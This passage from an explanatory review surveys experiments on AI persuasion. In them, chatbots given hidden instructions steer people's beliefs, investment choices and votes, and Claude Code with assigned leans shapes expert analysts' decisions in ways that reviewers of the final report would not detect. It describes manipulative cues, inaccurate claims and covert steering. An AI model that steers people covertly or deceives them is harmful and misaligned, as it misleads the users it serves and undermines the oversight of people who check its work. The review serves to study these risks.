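| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
| Health: agreed to see adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: gave up bonus for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The model changed people's beliefs more than their actions. In the policy experiments, non-explicit steering raised the share of opponents who changed their position by 14 percentage points, but raised the share who donated by only 2 or 3. The only clear effect on money was in finance, where more people staked their extra dollar. That increase could partly reflect the confidence people gain from discussing an investment, regardless of which fund the model recommended.

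### Cues and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model search Gemini's replies for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. These figures are rough, because the judging model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear cases but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to be difficult.

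The 8.8 per cent rate comes from a model that still had a covert goal, so it is not the rate for an ordinary assistant. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the user, manipulative cues appeared in 22.3 per cent of replies under non-explicit steering, but in only 1.9 per cent when the model was told to help the user decide. So the covert goal was enough to bring out manipulative cues without any instruction to use them.

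Using more cues often didn't increase the model's influence. The two kinds of steering didn't differ significantly in effect in nine of the table's 12 rows, including all four policy rows. In policy, the only subject in which Akbulut and colleagues counted the cues, the explicitly steered model used them in more than three times as many replies.

The three exceptions were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health, and explicit steering worked better in all three. Cues may help in finance and health, but nobody can check this without cue counts. Apart from the cues, the two sets of instructions also differed in that only the non-explicit set forbade deception.

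People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These correlations don't show which cues work. A model may appeal to fear or guilt because the person is already resisting, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they examined.

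The policy result poses a problem for anyone designing safeguards. A filter that caught every appeal to fear or guilt would have removed many of the cues but perhaps little of the influence, much of which may have come from the ordinary arguments around them. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which factual content made political messages from AI persuasive.

### The health result and the national differences

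In health, non-explicit steering backfired. People who already leaned towards the supplement Gemini was promoting were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to it (50 per cent) than after reading the cards (58 per cent). Under non-explicit steering, participants rated Gemini's helpfulness at 2.7 on a five-point scale in health, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made its conversation dull.

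The cards matter at least as much. The health cards were reviews from a supposed focus group, and people found them much more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The cards strengthened 58 per cent of beliefs in health but only 17 per cent in finance. After people talked to the model, their beliefs were more likely to have strengthened in health than in finance, under both kinds of steering. The odds ratios for strengthened beliefs are much larger in finance because its cards were so weak. The results for flipped beliefs support the view that people were easier to steer in finance, but the odds ratios alone exaggerate the difference between the two topics.

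The comparison between countries needs similar care. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act or give up money, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate to a policy campaign.

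But these comparisons pool everyone in each country, including those who only read the cards, so they show only that the samples responded differently to the whole exercise, not that an AI can manipulate people in one country more easily than in another. The responses may have differed because the policies and bonuses did, or because some people give more readily. Akbulut and colleagues conclude more modestly that developers should test a model where people will use it, which seems right.

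### A choice with a wrong answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was worse whatever the market did. Choosing that fund was therefore a mistake, which is hard to say of changing one's mind about farm subsidies. The working paper, from the University of Bayreuth, reports on 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 chose a fund. The others acted as advisers or stood in for a bank.

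Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, at 400 units to the pound, and first decided how much of it to put into an index fund every time. Only then did they see the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3 per cent. For someone investing *x* units per period, the final values are

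- provider A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*
- provider B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

where *G* is the growth of the index, which is the same for both. The two are equal when *x* is about 66.7. Provider A is better for anyone who invests less than that and provider B for anyone who invests more, and neither luck nor a taste for risk can change the ranking. With 100 units per period, for example, A yields 89.18*G* and B yields 91.18*G*.

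The chatbot was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning effort set to low. It received the amount the investor had chosen to put in and a secret instruction to favour one provider, which the researchers picked at random. When they asked the model to find the better provider instead, it was right in 99 per cent of 1,000 trials, so any bad advice came from the instruction and not from poor arithmetic. Investors had to send between one and ten messages, and the most common number was one.

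Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better provider. The next table gives the same percentage for investors who received advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
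| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutrally presented chatbot cut correct choices by 29 points when it promoted the worse provider and raised them by almost 24 when it promoted the better one. It had more influence than the untrained advisers in both directions. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and for the worse provider the difference could easily be due to chance, partly because only 200 investors spoke to a professional. Investors steered towards the worse provider by the neutral chatbot were still fairly satisfied with its advice, rating it 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 among those steered towards the better one.

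Disclosing the conflict of interest did not detectably protect investors. Those who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, these investors did 0.8 points better than investors with the neutral chatbot. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a modest benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

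This disclosure was weak, however. Investors didn't know how large the bonus was or, more importantly, which provider would trigger it, so they had reason to suspect the advice but couldn't tell in which direction it might be wrong. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's own may also have made it seem more expert, which could have offset some of the suspicion. A notice saying "we earn more if you choose provider A" might work better, but the experiment didn't include one. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg argued that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that the objectives built into the system are what matter.

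Greubel and colleagues also question whether financial knowledge protects people. Investors who put in 67 units or more tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7 per cent of them chose correctly without advice. A chatbot promoting the worse provider reduced that share to about 48 per cent. Among investors who put in less, only 28.1 per cent chose correctly without advice, and a chatbot promoting the better provider raised that share to 74 or 86 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented the chatbot.

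Skill may explain less of the gap between these groups than it seems. Provider B was the right choice for the larger investors and the wrong one for the smaller investors, and without advice most people in both groups chose it (88 and 72 per cent). Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people looked for the lower management fee, which can be sensible with real funds. If so, many of the larger investors were right by luck, and the chatbot talked them out of a habit. That is less impressive than talking them out of a sound calculation, though the result for the investor is the same.

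### Stakes, controls and instructions

The investors had little reason to check the advice. The fees and the rules for the index imply that choosing the worse provider cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, however much they had put in. The participant representing the bank stood to gain £2.50. It is quite reasonable to accept a chatbot's word to avoid a tedious calculation worth a few pence, and people might take more trouble over a pension. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment the user's problems were imaginary, and in Google DeepMind's, participants could give up at most a bonus of a few dollars.

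However, larger stakes don't reliably make people careful. Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors bought funds with needlessly high fees. The effects may therefore persist when the money is real, but these experiments don't measure how much they shrink.

The participants also had less information than most people do. They couldn't look up reputations or reviews for products that didn't exist, and the researchers had removed brand names from the shopping options. In the policy experiments, people couldn't leave the browser window to check that the campaign groups were real. A chatbot has unusual power over someone with no other source of information. People could have known about the policy questions beforehand, and the model changed fewer beliefs on those questions than it did in finance.

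The experiments also used different controls, so their main results mean different things. Akbulut and colleagues compared a conversation with a set of cards, so their odds ratios include every effect of talking rather than reading, such as getting answers to one's own questions and spending more time on the subject. None of their participants had an honest conversation with the same model. Sabour and colleagues included a helpful agent, so their comparison comes closer to testing the effect of the hidden goal.

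The best comparison is between the two columns of the index-fund table. The same chatbot, presented in the same way, promoted either the better or the worse provider to each investor at random. The results for the two groups differed by 53 points. The comparison with no advice is slightly weaker, because Greubel and colleagues recruited the advised and unadvised groups on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in age and region of origin. Adjusting for such differences changed the estimated harm only from 29 to 30 points.

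Even with a perfect control, these experiments would measure influence, not manipulation. Investors who chose correctly because of the chatbot's advice had deferred to it just as much as those who chose wrongly. None of the experiments establishes which bias, if any, the chatbots exploited. Deference to a confident adviser is a plausible explanation for the investors' choices, since most of them exchanged only a few messages with the chatbot.

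In every experiment, somebody had given the model its hidden goal. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what a dishonest operator could do, such as a shop or bank that wants to sell a particular product. Such an operator would need no special expertise, because a short instruction to a small, cheap model was enough to mislead many investors. They are much weaker evidence about how often a model would steer people for reasons of its own. They do suggest that a model with its own hidden goal would be effective if it behaved as these did, and that many of the people it steered would call it helpful.

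All three teams measured choices within minutes of the conversation. Some participants may have changed their minds again later, as one of the AI-box gatekeepers did. Delaying decisions that can wait might therefore undo some of the influence, but none of these experiments tested that.

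## Experiments on whether AI persuades by argument or by bias

In the covert-steering experiments, using more manipulative cues often gave the model no extra influence. In larger experiments on politics and conspiracy theories, chatbots tended to persuade best when they made many factual claims. Both results give some reason to doubt that chatbots persuade mainly by exploiting biases, since they should then do best when they tell stories, appeal to people's values or adapt to each person's character. But people may accept the factual claims because they have weighed them, or because they can't check them and take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case.

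### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. The models ranged from ones that could run on a laptop to some of the most advanced of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the model tried to persuade them. On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points further than in a control group. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

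The researchers then compared several things that might make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
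| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were steadily but modestly more persuasive. A hundredfold increase in computation would add an estimated 3.2 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

The reward model was a second model, trained to predict how far each possible reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, it picked the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. With its help, a small open model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This is the kind of selection described earlier, but for changed opinions instead of ratings. It had a similar drawback, as the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points in the open models.

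Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models eight different strategies. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques from political psychology, moral reframing (recasting an issue in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out with sympathetic questions), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so this figure doesn't prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion. The correlation behind it is also uncertain, averaging 0.76 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

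An automated fact-check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

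The falsehoods were probably a by-product. For a given number of claims, more inaccuracy was not associated with more persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it persuaded no better, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Elections in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion around real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The team ran similar experiments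 around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The conversations changed people's candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the effect remained weeks later. Factual arguments worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* In Canada and Poland, the researchers stopped some models from using factual claims, and those models became much less persuasive.

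The models again made inaccurate claims, although they had been instructed to be truthful. Those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to listen, whereas voters outside an experiment can end the conversation.

### The dispute over personalisation

A model that knows someone's character might be able to choose the bias most likely to work on them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a reader's psychological profile had more influence than generic ones, in a series of studies with 1,788 people in total. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4.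 When GPT-4 received its opponent's personal details, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties.

Other teams found little or no benefit from personalisation. In the British experiments, it added 0.43 points on average and never as much as one point. An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from fitting political messages to people's demographic details. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

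Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the teams measured. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles and measured, among other things, how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they would pay for a product. The British experiments used people's initial opinions, their reasons for them and some demographic facts, and measured changes of opinion. Salvi and colleagues compared a human with a model that had personal details, so their result combines the effect of those details with any other advantage the model had.

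The comparison groups also differed. A generic written message is the same for everyone, but a chatbot with no advance information about someone can still ask what they think and respond to their answers, so a profile adds less. An experiment with a few hundred people would also be too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points.

None of these experiments tested whether a psychological profile would help in a long conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) write in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they expect other research to find advantages from personalisation. The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without knowing their particular weaknesses.

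### Contests with paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A chat partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by succeeding.

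| Partner | Correct answers when steered to the right answer | Correct answers when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right, so Claude had more influence than the humans, both towards right answers and towards wrong ones. On net, it removed about 41 per cent of the errors people would have made alone and spoiled about 22 per cent of their correct answers. It was therefore somewhat more effective at steering people towards the truth, perhaps because people who knew an answer were hard to mislead. Misleading people still changed their scores more than helping them did, because they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

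Claude's lead also shrank by roughly one point per question, from about 13 points on the first. Its success declined significantly only when it argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people caught some of its errors and became more wary. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than humans at misleading people but had no significant advantage overall.

Results from this period varied widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled a small number of studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Most of the variation between studies came from the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the topic.

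Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional canvassers, winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters chose the political issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. None of the 275 people who argued about politics in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

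The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of material it could supply rather than better rhetoric. The models in the 2026 study also won while using fewer emphatic words, such as "completely", than the humans, although Liu and colleagues had suggested that such words helped Claude.

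Most of this influence wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

The same ability can correct mistakes. In experiments published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against their reasons. Belief fell substantially, and the effect was still there two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,290 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants' belief initially averaged about 82 on a 100-point scale.

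| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The AI's aim to persuade disclosed in advance | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. Without evidence, the model used stories and analogies instead, and asked people to think about those affected by the events. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to theories about events still in progress.

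These results make it unlikely that people were mainly deferring to a machine they thought neutral. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust moved by about 11 points. How people see the source can still matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study of conversations about economics, ChatGPT was less persuasive when it had a reputation for bias. The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points between versions, more than half of the whole effect, so the features that seemed not to matter may have mattered a little.

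The results for short replies are harder to reconcile with the political experiments. Short replies reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 26 to 18. If each claim added 0.30 points here too, the effect should have shrunk by about 2.5 points. The estimated effect was larger, though the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. A few claims that answer someone's own reasons may persuade more than a long list of general ones.

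### Whether people can tell good arguments from bad

People can respond to facts without judging them well. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study offers three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with sound reasoning, but the third is a bias. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

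Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

An experiment could separate argument from bias by having the same model argue for true and false conclusions, using sound arguments in some conversations and unsound ones in others. The number of claims, the length of the replies and the confidence of the wording would stay the same. Only some participants would be allowed to look things up. If people weigh arguments, the sound ones should be clearly more persuasive, especially when people can check them. Unsound arguments should persuade about as well if people respond instead to how much the model says.

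Two projects from 2026 carried out parts of this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. The first three of their four experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when arguing against the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it |
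|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |

A fact-check rated about 91 per cent of the theories as false, yet the first two versions promoted them about as well as they debunked them. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. Debunking did produce large changes more often. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

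The results for the third version are evidence that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. This version made about as many relevant factual claims as the standard one (12.0 per conversation against 12.6), but was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This was partly because the model wouldn't argue for the theory in some conversations. Even when it did, it had only 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. So people seem to respond to the content of the claims, though not reliably to whether they are true.

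The model could still mislead people with accurate claims by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Fact-checking each sentence would not detect this manipulation, which is similar to describing an epidemic only in terms of lives saved.

The other project, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), used questions about physics, probability and logic with definite answers. In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. The model always disagreed with them on the last question, and 76 per cent adopted its answer when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all four experiments, people were more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one only when they were already very confident of their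 own. This fits the view that people can judge an argument when they know the subject, but otherwise have little to judge it by.

Conversations were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. The explanation added something even when it was wrong, so people were not just deferring to the machine's verdict. But Jones and colleagues didn't vary the soundness of the arguments separately from the truth of the answer, and they barred participants from looking anything up. Neither project tested whether letting participants check would help.

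It is sensible to believe a source that is usually right, so accepting a false claim that one can't check isn't always a bias. If people trusted the AI for this reason, they should have stopped when they learned that it was unreliable, and to some extent they did. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

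Feedback didn't always protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, some students had just seen the assistant answer four questions in a row incorrectly. Sensible trust in a usually reliable source can't explain why 61 per cent of them still switched to its answer on a fifth question, which they had found difficult. Only about 40 per cent would have been expected to switch by chance.

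## Trials with professionals who work with or check an AI

Students who discuss a physics problem with a chatbot often know too little to judge its answer. Many safeguards rely on people who know far more, such as a radiologist who reads a scan with a computer's help or an analyst who signs a report that an AI helped write. Expertise often helps these people catch a machine's mistakes, but it seems to help much less when the machine favours one reasonable option over another.

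### Pilots, radiologists and estate agents

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some of the students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and they did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed its advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it (errors of commission). Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found both kinds of error among professional pilots in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998).

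Errors of omission are especially difficult for anyone who checks a machine's work. A checker can disagree with bad advice but may take the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well.

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that helps to detect tumours. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software, perhaps because they paid less attention to areas it hadn't marked. However, six readers is a small group, and if the researchers identified the best readers by their unaided scores, some of the six had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time even without the software.

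Experts are also prone to anchoring when no machine is involved. German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence leaned towards the number they had rolled. In another experiment that Requarth describes, researchers changed the asking prices on property listings and had estate agents and undergraduates value the homes. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students acknowledged the effect, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

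### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The estate agents' denials suggest that researchers can't measure influence on experts by asking the experts about it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by randomly choosing what the AI would recommend. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code on request.

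The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that 65 per cent of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience, and that all had passed a test of causal inference. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to the German site KIberblick in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

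Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40 per cent of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. To answer, an analyst had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them.

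| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare enrolled and other farms directly, adjusting for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
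| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

The first decision mattered because the board had asked about "productivity" without defining it. In an invented example, a farm grows 5.0 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000, and following the advice raises this to 5.2 tonnes at $1,060. Yield per hectare rises by 4 per cent, which is enough for the board, but yield per dollar falls by about 2 per cent, so the service fails on that measure. Both measures are valid, and the choice depends on whether the cooperative cares more about harvests or costs.

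For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted the option. An agent assigned to yield per hectare might have said that costs depend on fuel prices, which have nothing to do with good advice. An agent assigned to yield per dollar might have said that a bigger harvest is no use to a farmer who spends more on it than it is worth. Both arguments are sound, but most analysts would hear only one unless they asked for the other.

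On the first four decisions, the analysts chose their agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about half the time by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested four effects.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean, in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
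| Making a recommendation that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after taking one | 53 | below 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent had no influence, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The first and last effects are therefore clear, and the two in the middle could be due to chance.

The 72 points and the 86 per cent are two measures of the same result. If 86 per cent of analysts choose an option when the agent favours it, and 14 per cent choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points. Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever side the agent took, and half of those choices matched the agent's side by chance.

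### Persuaded, or without a view

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and it compares this to anchoring. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Having an opinion first gave analysts limited protection. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. The 53-point effect implies that analysts switched only about 7 per cent of the time when the agent agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts can't explain much of the switching. These figures must rest on fewer decisions than the main result, because analysts seldom took a side first. If they did so in 23 per cent of roughly 200 decisions, and the agent disagreed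 in half of those, only about two dozen decisions tested whether analysts would keep their view.

Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Someone who finds both options acceptable has little reason to spend time arguing with a competent assistant. Analysts might follow a human colleague's suggestion in the same way, but the trial had no human adviser for comparison.

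The economist Alex Imas nevertheless called the result classic subliminal manipulation, according to 新智元. This seems too strong in one respect, since the agent gave its reasons openly and nobody found that it had deceived anyone about the data. KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying that its influence came from "making the case for only one option". Yet a rough test for manipulation is whether the other description would have led to the same choice. The coin flips come close to such a test, and in most decisions it would not have. It also matters that the instruction was hidden, because the analysts didn't know that the agent had a side to argue, and none of them guessed that someone had assigned it one.

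### How four small choices decided a large one

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no clear effect. By then the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so there was less to argue about. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, which the agent had largely determined.

According to 新智元, each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. Suppose the estimate is 3.5 per cent when the choices cancel out, and each choice raises or lowers it by 1.5 points. Four coin flips have 16 equally likely results. In six of them, two choices raise the estimate and two lower it, which leaves it at 3.5 per cent, within the threshold range. In the other ten, the estimate is at least 3 points higher or lower, and the recommendation is obvious. Someone who knew only the results of the coin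 flips could therefore usually predict what the analyst would tell the board.

In the real trial, the four leans predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so knowing the leans removed more than half of the wrong guesses. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and a prediction rule based on a few dozen people can look more accurate than it is. The analysis also leaves out anyone who chose a compromise, such as running the service for another year. Even so, the mechanism is hard to doubt, given how strongly the leans affected the choices and the choices affected the estimate.

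A person who reviews only the finished report would find no mistake, because the recommendation matches the estimate and the code runs correctly. An attacker who wanted a particular recommendation wouldn't need to argue for it. They could have the agent make choices that favor it on a few technical details that seem to have little to do with it.

### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

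Some of this overlap proves little, because there are few reasons to prefer yield per hectare and an analyst who had never spoken to the agent might well give the same ones. The 77 per cent figure would be more informative alongside the rate among analysts who worked without the agent. The form also asked people to justify their choices, not to name their advisers. The near-verbatim passages are harder to explain as coincidence. Whatever the reason for the overlap, the answers would have misled anyone trying to find out how much the agent had contributed. Turner, who writes about data science, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully show its influence.

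### How far to trust the result

The analysts made no error by following the agent, because both options were defensible. Most research on automation bias uses questions with right answers, which lets researchers separate sensible reliance from excessive reliance, but that is not possible here. The trial shows that the agent's preferences replaced the analysts' judgement, and whether this did any harm depends on whose preferences they were. In the trial a coin toss set them, whereas a supplier that sold both the agent and the advisory service would have an interest in what the analysts chose.

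The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registration is meant to stop people from choosing their tests after seeing the results, so registering late weakens that safeguard. This might matter for a borderline significant effect, such as the 17 points, but the choice of test seems unlikely to have produced the 72 points.

The setting may matter more. KIberblick notes that the trial used a single task with artificial data, and that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. An agricultural economist who had spent years comparing yields might have a firm view on how to measure them. The agent was also told to take a side. Ordinary agents aren't, but they aren't neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

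### Fewer mistakes with the agent

Working with the agent had benefits. The researchers also collected analyses from 11 people who worked without AI, and the Chinese site IT之家 reports the comparison in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

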